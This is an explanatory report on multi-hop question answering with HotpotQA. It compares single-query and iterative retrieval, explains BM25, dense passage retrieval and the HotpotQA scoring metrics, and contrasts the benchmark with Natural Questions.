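# Multi-hop question answering with HotpotQA: one search compared with several, and what the difference shows about small language models

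## How a system finds evidence for a question

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions from a large collection of text without being told which document holds the answer. Research systems usually search Wikipedia. Often one passage is enough, and the question is called single-hop. A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more documents. HotpotQA, a benchmark of about 113,000 questions, concentrates on multi-hop questions. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, asked paid workers to write questions that draw on two Wikipedia articles. In direct retrieval, a system searches once, using the question itself as the query, and answers from the results. In iterative retrieval, it searches several times and uses earlier results to shape later queries.

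Whether it searches once or several times, the system has a corpus, a retriever and a model that reads the results and answers. The corpus is a collection of texts cut into passages short enough to compare with a question. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words. HotpotQA's corpus holds only the opening paragraph of each article, a little over five million paragraphs. Reading all of them for every question would be far too slow, so the retriever ranks the passages by their relevance to the query and passes the top five to a hundred to the model. The model then writes an answer or marks one in the text. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) helped establish this design with DrQA, a system in which a retriever picked five articles and a neural network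 looked for the answer in them. The design's weakness is that the model never reads what the retriever leaves out.

### How a retriever scores a passage

The older way to rank passages is to count the words they share with the query. The standard formula for this is BM25, which grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others in the 1970s and 1980s. It adds up one term for each word $t$ of the query:

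$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} \text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{tf}{tf + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)}$$

Here $tf$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, $dl$ is the passage's length and $avdl$ is the average passage length in the corpus. The factor idf measures the word's rarity and is roughly the logarithm of the number of passages in the corpus divided by the number that contain the word. In a corpus of five million passages, a word found in 100 of them has an idf of about 10.8, and a word found in a million has an idf of about 1.6. The fraction grows as the word is repeated but levels off below 1. With the common setting $k_1 = 1.2$ and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 0.45, two give 0.63 and ten give 0.89. The constant $b$ controls how much the score of a long passage is reduced for its length. The score does not depend on word order or meaning.

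Dense retrieval tries to remove that last limit. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage has the word "villain" instead. Their retriever uses two copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, one for questions and one for passages. Each turns its text into a vector of 768 numbers. The system scores a passage by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It computes the passage vectors in advance, so when a question arrives it only has to encode the question and look for the passages with the highest scores. During training, the two networks learn to score the right passage for each question above passages that belong to other questions, and above a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer.

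Karpukhin and colleagues found that dense retrieval did better than BM25 on four of five question sets and worse on the fifth, SQuAD. SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them and reused its words, which the researchers suspect is part of the reason. HotpotQA's writers also had their paragraphs in front of them, so word matching probably works better there than it would for questions typed into a search engine. Both methods also share a limit that matters more for what follows. They score a passage against the text of the query, so both are likely to miss the right article if the query lacks the name that would lead to it.

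### From passages to an answer

The name retrieval-augmented generation comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system took passages from a dense retriever, joined each passage to the question, and had a generator with 400 million parameters write the answer freely, where earlier systems had mostly copied a span of text. In one version the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the top $k$ passages $z$:

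$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The generator in this formula works from one passage at a time, so it is poorly suited to questions whose evidence is split between two passages. People now use the term "retrieval-augmented generation" more loosely, for almost any system that gives retrieved text to a language model. These systems commonly put all the passages into one prompt.

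A language model can also answer from memory, without any passages. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) called this closed-book question answering in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, and trained versions of the T5 model to do it. On Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real Google queries, the version with 220 million parameters got 25.9% right and the version with 11 billion got 32.6%. Because a model can answer from memory, a correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which none of its retrieved passages contained the answer.

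A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. There is no agreed size limit for a small model, as *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) points out. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes fitting language models into a mobile app, typically counts models under 3 billion parameters as small, while *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) goes up to 12 billion and occasionally beyond. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) uses a more practical test: whether the model fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be useful. Most models below 10 billion parameters passed that test in 2025. Here, a small language model means a generative model of up to about 8 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary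 laptop can hold.

Two scores recur in nearly every experiment on these benchmarks. Both go back to *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the question set of that name. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first puts both answers into lower case and strips out punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". It then computes precision, the share of the given answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the given answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

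$$F1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The documentation of LlamaIndex, a software library for retrieval systems, includes a HotpotQA question that asks for the New York home of the director of the film *Big Stone Gap*. The reference answer is "Greenwich Village, New York City". The model answered "Greenwich Village", which most people would call right, but EM is 0 because the strings differ. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/5, so F1 is 0.57.

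Exact match marks enough correct answers wrong to matter. When Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 Natural Questions answers that it had marked wrong, they judged only 62% to be actually wrong. In 20 cases the model had worded the right answer differently, for example by giving an actress's full name where the reference had the short one. F1 reduces this problem but creates a smaller one by giving partial credit to wrong answers. A date with the wrong day but the right month and year scores 0.67. The HotpotQA script gives no partial credit on yes/no questions, so "yes, both" scores zero when the reference answer is "yes". A model that tends to answer in sentences therefore loses points for reasons unrelated to search or reasoning.

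### A question that needs two articles

Yang and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a question about the Seattle rock band Mother Love Bone: what was the former band of the member who died just before the release of "Apple"? The answer is Malfunkshun. HotpotQA supplies two paragraphs as evidence. The first opens the article on Mother Love Bone and describes the death of its frontman, Andrew Wood, days before the planned release of its debut album, "Apple". The second opens the article on *Return to Olympus*, Malfunkshun's only album, which was released after the band had split up and its lead singer, Andrew Wood, had died.

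A search with the question as the query should easily find the Mother Love Bone paragraph, because the question includes the names of the band and the album, and both are rare enough to weigh heavily in BM25. The words "died", "release" and "band" also match. The paragraph names Andrew Wood, who is not mentioned in the question, but it does not contain the answer. Wood is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links the first document to the second.

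The paragraph on *Return to Olympus* is harder to find from the question alone. It includes the words "Mother Love Bone" in a parenthesis about Wood's later career, so a long enough list of results might include it. But it lacks the word "Apple", and nothing in the question distinguishes it from the other articles that mention the band, such as those on its surviving members and their later groups. Once the system has read the first paragraph, it can search for "Andrew Wood", which matches fewer competing articles. The full name helps because "Wood" alone also matches a lot of text about timber. The sentence about his death gives only the surname, but the sentence before it gives the first name. A query for the full name may also return Wood's own Wikipedia article, which now mentions both bands in its opening sentence, so the second search can succeed without returning the paragraph that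 the question's writer used.

Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, measured how much a good second query can add across HotpotQA. One of their example questions is what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The ideal first query is the phrase about the role, and the ideal second query is "Shirley Temple", a name that has to come from the first result. They compared ten passages from a single search using the question with five passages from each of two ideal queries, so that the model had the same amount to read. They measured recall, how often the needed paragraph was among the results. The ideal queries raised recall by about 7 percentage points for the first paragraph and 49 for the second. The procedure that generated these queries had access to the target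 paragraphs, so the 49 points are closer to an upper limit than to what a working system gains. The results still show that a single search falls short mostly in finding the second paragraph.

Some HotpotQA questions have no such gap. A comparison question names the two entities to be compared. Another of Qi and colleagues' examples asks whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. Both names are in the question, so a system can look up each one without reading anything first.

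Even with both paragraphs, the model needs several steps to answer the Mother Love Bone question. It has to identify Wood as the member who died, match him to the lead singer in the *Return to Olympus* paragraph, and connect "the band" in that paragraph to Malfunkshun in the sentence before. It also has to use the description of Wood as "later" of Mother Love Bone to establish that Malfunkshun was his former band. Mother Love Bone grew out of two earlier groups, Malfunkshun and Green River, so a model that misidentifies the member who died could easily answer Green River.

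Answering the question involves three tasks: finding the first document, forming the next query, and combining the facts. The retriever mostly handles the first task. In many systems, the language model forms the next query. This differs from ordinary reading comprehension because the model has to pick out a detail that doesn't answer the question but is needed for the next search. Combining the facts is ordinary reading comprehension over two texts instead of one.

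A failure at any of the three can lead to the same wrong answer, and EM and F1 score only the answer. A model that happens to have memorized the facts of Andrew Wood's career can also score full marks without doing any of the three. Separating these failures requires experiments that hold some of the tasks fixed. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026), for example, gives small models passages that are certain to contain the answer, which removes search from the test. The rest of this report draws on experiments of this kind to examine which of the tasks small language models fail at.

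## How HotpotQA was built and what it scores

A HotpotQA score measures how well a system combines facts from two articles only if the questions need both. Yang and colleagues tried to ensure this by choosing the two articles for each question before anyone wrote it. In pilot studies, they had given crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, and for most sets it was hard to think of a sensible question that needed more than one paragraph.

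### Choosing the pairs

The researchers built a directed graph from the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every article in a copy of English Wikipedia dated October 1, 2017. They used these links because a link often marks a real relation between two things, and an article's first paragraph usually holds facts worth asking about. An edge $(a,b)$ means that the first paragraph of article $a$ links to article $b$. The subject of $b$ can usually serve as the bridge entity, as Thom Yorke does in a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born.

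Many links are useless for this purpose. A huge number of articles link to countries they have little to do with, and workers struggled to ask about technical subjects such as the IPv4 internet protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore restricted $b$ to 591 categories drawn from Wikipedia's lists of popular pages. They sampled pairs from each category and checked by hand whether the pairs could support a two-article question. Using popular pages tilts the benchmark toward well-known subjects, which a language model is more likely to have memorized.

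Workers could use the link between two articles in different ways. In the Mother Love Bone example, the link presumably ran from *Return to Olympus* to Mother Love Bone, which the question names, but the entity a reader has to find is Andrew Wood. The data files label every question "bridge" or "comparison". Questions get the bridge label because of how the researchers picked the pair of articles, so some bridge questions have no unnamed entity to find.

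For comparison questions, the researchers compiled 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth. They picked a list at random, favoring longer lists, and then picked two entries from it. One example asks whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. A reader can answer some comparison questions, such as "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", from one article alone, so the researchers also had workers write some yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

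Under the sampling procedure, workers received a linked pair 75% of the time and a pair from a list 25% of the time. Half of the comparison tasks, or one task in eight overall, required a yes/no question. The share in the finished dataset may be lower, since only 6 of the 100 answers that Yang and colleagues examined were yes or no.

### What the workers did

The workers, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw the introductory paragraphs of both articles and wrote a question that required reasoning over the two. The announcement on the HotpotQA website gives the example "In which city was Facebook launched?" The article on Mark Zuckerberg puts the launch at Harvard University, and the Harvard article puts the university in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to a footnote, Facebook's own article didn't mention the city when the researchers checked. The workers could see only their two paragraphs,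 so they couldn't tell whether a third article answered the question by itself. In the full-wiki setting, where a system searches all the opening paragraphs, a question written for two articles may therefore need only one.

The workers had to use entities' complete names in their questions. This made most questions unambiguous to a reader who didn't have the paragraphs. Complete names also make the named article easier to find by matching words.

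They then marked the supporting facts, the sentences that determine the answer. The Mother Love Bone question has more than usual, with two from one paragraph and three from the other. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, translated HotpotQA into a mixture of 24 languages and audited the original data. They counted 18,005 supporting facts for the 7,405 development questions, about 2.4 each. They also found a few obvious defects, including a supporting-fact label that points to sentence 902 of a much shorter paragraph.

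Bonuses may have affected the quality of the questions. Yang and colleagues gave them to the workers who wrote the most questions and, in a second arrangement, to those who wrote the most per hour. They meant the bonuses to improve quality as well as speed, but it's often quicker to write a question about one paragraph than one that connects two.

### Sorting the questions by difficulty

This process yielded 112,779 valid questions, which Yang and colleagues divided as follows.

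| Subset | Questions | Where they come from |
|---|---:|---|
| Easy training | 18,089 | Workers whose questions mostly needed one paragraph |
| Medium training | 56,814 | Answered correctly and confidently by the 2018 model |
| Hard training | 15,661 | The remaining questions, divided at random |
| Development | 7,405 | The remaining questions, divided at random |
| Distractor test | 7,405 | The remaining questions, divided at random |
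| Full-wiki test | 7,405 | The remaining questions, divided at random |

To filter out single-hop questions, the researchers read about three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who had written over 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample could be answered from one paragraph, the researchers put all of that worker's questions in the easy training set. Because they sorted by worker, single-hop questions from generally careful workers stayed among the multi-hop ones. They did not check the less productive workers.

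The researchers then ran their own question-answering model on the other 94,690 questions using three-fold cross-validation, in which they split the questions into three parts and answered each part with a model trained on the other two. The model answered 60% of the questions correctly with high confidence, as judged by a cutoff on its loss, and these became the medium training set. It got the remaining 37,876 wrong or answered them without enough confidence, and the researchers labeled these hard.

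Every development and test question therefore comes from the pool that was difficult for a 2018 model, so a system's score on them probably understates how it would do on all the questions the workers wrote. "Hard" here doesn't mean that a question involves more steps. By the researchers' hand count, 93.3% of the medium questions and 92.0% of the development questions were multi-hop. The hard questions weren't clearly harder to search for either. Yang and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 on mean average precision, a retrieval score that rises as the needed paragraphs move up the ranking, and got 41.9 for medium questions, 42.8 for development questions and 45.9 for test questions. So the selection mostly picked out questions that were hard for one kind of neural network to read, and the same questions may not be hard for today's language models, which have a different architecture.

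Selecting questions that a model fails probably also selects a disproportionate share of flawed ones, because a model also "fails" when the reference answer is wrong or lists only one of several good answers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such problems in random samples from 15 benchmarks. They ran several leading language models on each question and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In three reading benchmarks, including HotpotQA, they found problems with up to 30% of the examples, mostly because the questions were too open for anyone to list all the acceptable answers. Even a perfect reader would therefore score well below 100% on exact match.

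### The kinds of reasoning

Yang and colleagues manually classified 100 questions from the development and test sets and another 100 from the combined medium and hard training sets.

| What the question requires | Development and test | Medium and hard training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identifying a bridge entity, then a fact about it | 42% | 38% |
| Comparing two entities | 27% | 20% |
| Finding the entity that has several properties | 15% | 29% |
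| Inferring an entity's property through a bridge | 6% | 2% |
| Other reasoning with more than two supporting facts | 2% | 7% |
| Only one paragraph | 6% | 2% |
| Unanswerable | 2% | 2% |

The largest group is the one for which iterative retrieval seems made. One question asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The tournament's paragraph names Buddy Hield, and Hield's paragraph puts him at the Sacramento Kings. (The answer depends on the 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Hield has since played for other teams, so a model that answers from more recent knowledge gets no credit.)

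The comparison questions name both entities but may require further reasoning after the search. To decide whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, a system has to find the list of members in each band's paragraph and count the names. The answer is yes, because both had three.

Other questions ask the reader to identify an entity from several properties, such as which former Pittsburgh Pirate was nicknamed "The Cobra". The reader is meant to take the former Pirates listed in one paragraph and match them with the paragraph on Dave Parker, which gives his nickname. But a search for the nickname might well lead straight to Parker, and a reader who assumes the question is accurate would not need the list. In another of the researchers' counts, these questions make up 32% of the medium training set, about double their share of the development set. The 2018 model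 evidently answered many of them easily.

In the 6% of questions where the reader infers a property through a bridge, the reader has to apply a fact about one entity to another. For example, one question asks for the city where Marine Air Control Group 28 is located. One paragraph says a Marine squadron is based at the Cherry Point air station, and the other says Cherry Point is in Havelock, North Carolina.

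The percentages are rough because they come from samples of 100. The true share of bridge chains could easily be as low as 32% or as high as 52%. Still, about half the questions probably leave out the name that a second search would need. The 6% for single-hop questions reflects the researchers' judgment of what a question requires, but later tests that removed evidence suggest that models can answer far more of the questions from one paragraph.

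### The distractor and full-wiki settings

In the distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the gold paragraphs, which the question's writer saw. Yang and colleagues found the other eight by searching Wikipedia with the question itself, so these distractors resemble the wrong results that direct retrieval would return. They ranked paragraphs by tf-idf, using both single words and two-word phrases. Like BM25, tf-idf scores word matches and gives more weight to rare words. Barati and colleagues found that 60 of the 7,405 development questions have fewer than ten paragraphs. They call the task selection, not retrieval, because the gold paragraphs are always in the set.

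In the full-wiki setting, the system has to find its evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The 2018 system did this with a single search in two stages. It counted how many of the question's words and two-word phrases each paragraph contained, and raised the required number until at most 5,000 paragraphs remained. Then it ranked these by tf-idf and kept the top ten. The full-wiki development file comes with these ten paragraphs, according to the instructions in the HotpotQA code repository. They may not include the gold paragraphs, since the retriever is what the developers call "pretty basic", and they encourage users to substitute their own. Two full-wiki scores may therefore be based on different passages, and a difference between them can come from the retriever, the model or both.

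The two settings have separate test sets. If they shared one, the ten paragraphs supplied in the distractor setting would reveal most of what a system has to search for in the full-wiki setting. The organizers keep the test answers secret and score submissions themselves. The development answers are public, so researchers can score their systems on the development set without submitting them, as Barati and colleagues did.

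### The joint score

Yang and colleagues wanted systems to give their evidence as well as their answer. A system submits a list of sentences, each identified by the paragraph's title and the sentence's number, and *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py* compares this list with the one the worker marked. Precision is the share of the submitted sentences that the worker also marked, and recall is the share of the worker's sentences that the system submitted. The joint score multiplies these by the precision and recall of the answer:

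$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{ans}}P_{\text{sup}},\qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{ans}}R_{\text{sup}},\qquad \text{joint } F1 = \frac{2P_{\text{joint}}R_{\text{joint}}}{P_{\text{joint}}+R_{\text{joint}}}$$

Suppose that a worker marked three sentences and that a system answers perfectly but submits four sentences, two of them right. Its supporting-fact precision is 1/2 and its recall 2/3. Because answer precision and recall are both 1, the joint values are the same, and joint F1 is

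$$\frac{2\times\frac12\times\frac23}{\frac12+\frac23}=\frac{4}{7}\approx 0.57.$$

Barati and colleagues point out that joint F1 is not the product of the two F1 scores. For example, the "Greenwich Village" answer to the *Big Stone Gap* question had a precision of 1, a recall of 2/5 and an F1 of 0.57. If a system gives that answer with the same four sentences, its supporting-fact F1 is also 0.57, and the product of the two is 0.33. The joint precision is 1/2 and the joint recall is 4/15, which gives a joint F1 of 0.35. The script calculates joint F1 for each question and then averages the results, so a system's two average F1 scores are not enough to work out its joint F1. Joint exact match is stricter, since a question counts only if the answer and the entire list of sentences are right.

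### The 2018 baseline and the human score

The first system tested on HotpotQA was Yang and colleagues' own, a recurrent neural network based on a leading design for single-hop reading. It is mostly of historical interest. They trained it to answer with "yes", "no" or a span of the text, and to mark supporting facts at the same time. For the full-wiki test, they used the same model, trained on distractor data, and gave it the ten paragraphs from the search.

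| Test | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline, distractor test set | 58.99 | 66.62 | 41.37 |
| Baseline, full-wiki test set | 34.40 | 40.69 | 17.85 |
| Baseline, separate sample, ten paragraphs | 68.99 | 74.67 | 52.37 |
| Baseline, separate sample, gold paragraphs only | 74.67 | 90.41 | 68.15 |
| Crowd worker, same separate sample | 91.40 | 90.04 | 82.55 |

The human score comes from 1,000 questions drawn from the development and test sets. At least three new workers answered each question and marked its supporting facts. The researchers treated the original worker's answer as the prediction and compared it with whichever new answer matched it best. The resulting score of 91.40 therefore measures agreement between people, one of whom had written the question. The 32-point gap between this score and the baseline's 58.99 on the test set isn't a fair measure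 of how far the model was behind people, because the baseline scored 10 points higher on this sample. Yang and colleagues don't explain why, but the most likely reason is that an answer could match any of several references. The original workers also had only two paragraphs in front of them when they wrote their questions, so the fairest comparison is with the baseline's 74.67 on the same questions with only the gold paragraphs, which leaves a gap of about 17 points.

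The workers agreed less about evidence than about answers. The original worker's list of supporting facts exactly matched the closest of the new lists for only 61.5% of questions. A system can lose points for choosing reasonable sentences that differ from the original worker's.

In a further experiment on the development set, the baseline's answer F1 was 58.28 with ten paragraphs. Removing the distractors, which left only the two gold paragraphs, raised it to 63.58, and keeping only the supporting facts raised it to 66.98. Replacing the supplied paragraphs with full-wiki search lowered F1 by 24 points. The drop was much larger for bridge questions than for comparison questions, as one would expect if the search kept missing the second article. But even when given only the sentences it needed, the model was still 33 points short of a perfect score. Some of that shortfall comes from flawed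 questions and strict scoring. The rest comes from failures to read and combine facts, which better search would not have fixed.

Specialized systems have since become much better in both settings. By late June 2024, the highest answer F1 on the official HotpotQA leaderboard was 85.04 with distractors, from a 2023 entry, and 80.52 in the full-wiki setting, from a 2021 entry. The gap between the settings was almost 25 points for the baseline but under 5 between these two systems, so better retrieval had recovered most of what the single tf-idf search lost.

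### What an answer score leaves out

Two entries on that leaderboard show how little the answer score can reveal about evidence. Both are from mid-2021 and have an answer F1 of about 80.3 with distractors, but their joint F1 scores are 71.46 and 52.50. The second entry's joint score is lower because it almost never submitted the right list of sentences. That doesn't prove that it reasoned worse, since its developers may have put little effort into predicting which sentences to list.

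The joint score isn't proof of reasoning either. In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) describe a model like the 2018 baseline that gave the right answer but listed one relevant and one irrelevant sentence as evidence, leaving out the sentence that contained the answer. Its joint F1 was still 0.5. They also retrained a later model, built by Qi and colleagues for iterative retrieval, and tested it with distractors. Almost 12% of its answers came from sentences it hadn't listed as evidence. When Schuff and colleagues deleted up to four of the listed sentences, 23% of the answers didn't change. The remaining text may have contained a second source for some of those answers, but the deleted sentences evidently weren't necessary for them.

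Schuff and colleagues then had 40 people judge whether three models' answers were right. Each person saw the answers and evidence of either one model or the human annotators. The more a model's evidence helped people judge correctly, the lower its joint F1 was. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but a higher joint F1 didn't guarantee more useful evidence.

Generative language models usually return just an answer, so studies of them often report only exact match and F1. Besides recalling an answer from memory, a model can score without combining facts by guessing or by reading only one document. Asked about LostAlone and Guster, it may count the members of both bands or simply guess "yes". It may find Dave Parker by checking his nickname against the list of former Pirates, or by reading only the paragraph about him, which gives the nickname. Both methods earn the same score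 in each example, although only the first uses two documents.

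## Natural Questions and retrieval with one query

The 2018 HotpotQA baseline lost 24 points of F1 when it had to find its own evidence with one search. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries, one search usually finds a passage with the answer. Part of this difference comes from the questions themselves, because one paragraph can usually answer a Natural Questions item. The rest comes from how researchers count a successful search on each benchmark.

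### Questions from a search engine

In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) started from queries that several people had typed into Google within a short period. They kept queries of eight words or more that looked like questions, such as "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s", if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five search results. An annotator then worked with the question and that single page.

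The annotator first decided, without seeing the page, whether the question was a clear request for a fact. The annotator then chose a long answer, the earliest paragraph, table or list on the page with enough information to infer the answer completely. If the page had the information but no single element contained all of it, the annotator marked the question as having no answer. Finally, the annotator looked inside the long answer for a short one and recorded one or more entities, "yes" or "no", or nothing. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the examples and a short answer for 36%. The public release has 307,373 training examples with one annotation each and 7,830 development examples with five. The researchers kept back another 7,842 examples for testing.

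They collected five annotations because people often disagree about these questions. When 25 annotators were asked where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, they gave 11 different correct short answers, and five annotators thought no short answer was adequate. The railroads question doesn't specify a country. Four experts reviewed a sample of short answers and judged 51% clearly correct, 33% correct but debatable and 16% wrong.

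If at least two of the five Natural Questions annotators gave an answer, a system has to match one of their answers. Otherwise, it has to decline to answer. A single annotator scored this way got an F1 of 73.4 on long answers and 57.5 on short ones. F1 here combines precision and recall over whole answers, not over shared words. To estimate a ceiling, the researchers pooled 20 annotations of each question and took the most common answer, which raised the scores to 87.2 and 75.7.

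Yang and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 98.77 for HotpotQA answers by taking the best match among several workers for each question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that a system may not be able to reach a ceiling calculated this way. Comparing the two benchmarks' ceilings therefore can't show which one has clearer questions.

### Taking the page away

In the original task, the system receives the Wikipedia page along with the question. Most retrieval research uses an open version, in which the system gets only the question and has to search all of Wikipedia. Karpukhin and colleagues took their open version from earlier work by Kenton Lee, Ming-Wei Chang and Kristina Toutanova. This version keeps only questions with short answers, which leaves 79,168 for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing.

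This selection makes the open version even more single-hop than the original queries. Questions whose evidence was scattered over several paragraphs have no short answer, so the selection removes them. A few of the remaining questions may still need more than one passage. In the paragraph-level version used in *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026), each question has between one and three gold paragraphs, always on the same page. Cutting articles into 100-word passages can also separate an answer from the sentence needed to understand it. Some questions lose their original evidence because Karpukhin and colleagues removed tables and lists from their copy of Wikipedia, and tables made up 19% of the long answers.

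| | Natural Questions, open version | HotpotQA, full-wiki setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the question | People using Google | Paid crowd workers |
| Had the writer seen the evidence? | Presumably not | Yes, both paragraphs |
| Evidence behind the answer | One paragraph, table or list | Two paragraphs from two articles |
| Successful answer | Matches any accepted short answer | Matches the one reference answer |
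| Successful search, as usually counted | Any passage contains the answer | The two gold paragraphs are in the results |

People who haven't read the article often word their questions differently from it, which makes Natural Questions a hard test for BM25 and a good one for dense retrieval.

### How dense passage retrieval learns

The dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built is called DPR. With $E_Q$ for its question encoder and $E_P$ for its passage encoder, the dot product that scores a passage is

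$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

For each question, training reduces the following loss, where $p^+$ is the right passage and each $p^-_j$ is a wrong one:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The fraction can be read as the probability that the retriever assigns to the right passage. Suppose the right passage scores 80 and two wrong ones score 79 and 78. The fraction is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the wrong passages' scores fall to 75 and 74, the loss is about 0.01, and the question has little further effect on the encoders.

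The retriever needs many wrong passages to learn from, and encoding a separate set for every question would take a lot of computation. DPR instead reuses the passages already in the batch, the group of examples that it processes together. In a batch of 128 questions, each question is paired with its own right passage, and the other 127 questions' passages serve as wrong ones. A single matrix multiplication gives all 16,384 scores. DPR also adds one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacks the answer. All the questions in the batch share these hard negatives, so each question has 255 wrong passages.

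Both choices improved retrieval. On the development questions, top-20 accuracy was 63.1% with seven wrong passages drawn from the whole training set and 69.1% with seven from the same batch. Using 127 from the batch raised it to 73.0%, and adding the hard negatives raised it to 78.0%. Passages about unrelated subjects are easy to reject, whereas hard negatives probably teach the retriever to distinguish a passage that answers the question from one that only shares its words.

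On the test set, DPR's top-20 accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 59.1% for BM25. With 100 passages, the scores were 85.4% and 73.7%. When a second model picked answers out of the retrieved passages, exact match was 41.5% with DPR and 32.6% with BM25. This 8.9-point gap is less than half the 19.3-point gap in top-20 accuracy.

The two methods also fail on different questions. For "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", BM25's top result was a passage about British cycling that repeats the names of both countries, while DPR found the article on the Irish Sea. But when asked who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 found the right passage, and DPR returned one about a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl. DPR's weakness with rare names is a concern for HotpotQA, where the second search often depends on a rare name.

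### Single-query results in 2025 and 2026

Top-20 accuracy, the measure DPR used, has improved modestly since 2020. In *From Retrieval to Generation*, Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) reran several retrievers on the same 21 million passages. BM25 scored 62.9%, DPR 79.2% and a version of DPR with additional pretraining 81.4%. When a large language model reordered that version's results, the score rose to 84.9%. Reordering requires no new query, but it can only promote passages the search has already found. In *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages*, Chang (2025) reached 80.4% by training DPR with up to three correct passages per question, using a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

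Newer embedding models, which turn text into vectors, are usually scored differently, by the share of the passages marked as relevant that appear in the top ten. *SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark for spoken search queries, also includes results for typed ones. On the typed version of Natural Questions, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 85.2% and BM25 scored 47.3%. EmbeddingGemma, with 300 million parameters, scored 84.5%, so finding evidence for questions like these doesn't require a large model.

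These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on unfamiliar questions. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) reports that MTEB v2, a widely used set of tests for embedding models, leaves out Natural Questions because developers often fine-tune on it.

### Two meanings of recall

DPR's top-20 accuracy counts a search as successful if any of the 20 passages contains the answer. The passage can come from any article and doesn't have to support the answer. If the answer is "1990", a passage about something else that happened in 1990 may count. But accepting only the annotated paragraph would be too strict. As *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) points out, annotators marked the first paragraph that answered the question, so equally good ones further down the page may be unmarked.

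Checking whether the retrieved passages contain the answer string is a poor measure of retrieval on HotpotQA. Some answers are just "no", a word that appears in almost any set of passages, and a passage about either entity in a comparison question may contain the answer without settling the comparison. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore reports this kind of recall only for HotpotQA's bridge questions. Even on those, a search for the Mother Love Bone question would count as a success if it found any passage that mentions Malfunkshun, including one that doesn't show how the band is connected to the question.

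Most HotpotQA experiments therefore check for the two gold paragraphs, but count them differently. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) defines recall as the share of gold passages found, averaged over the questions. A retriever that finds only one of the two paragraphs for each question scores 50% by this definition, even though it never finds complete evidence. A stricter measure gives credit only when both paragraphs are in the results. *RARE* (2026) reports both measures for BM25 on a set of general Wikipedia questions. The top ten passages contained 64.6% of the required information on average, but all of it for only 44.2% of the questions.

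A simple calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a retriever finds each gold paragraph 80% of the time and that finding one has no bearing on finding the other. It then finds both for

$$0.8\times0.8=0.64$$

or 64% of the questions. It finds exactly one for 32% and neither for 4%. Its average recall is still 80%, so the same retriever can score 80 or 64 depending on the definition. To find both paragraphs 80% of the time, it would have to find each one about 89% of the time.

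### When the question doesn't name the second article

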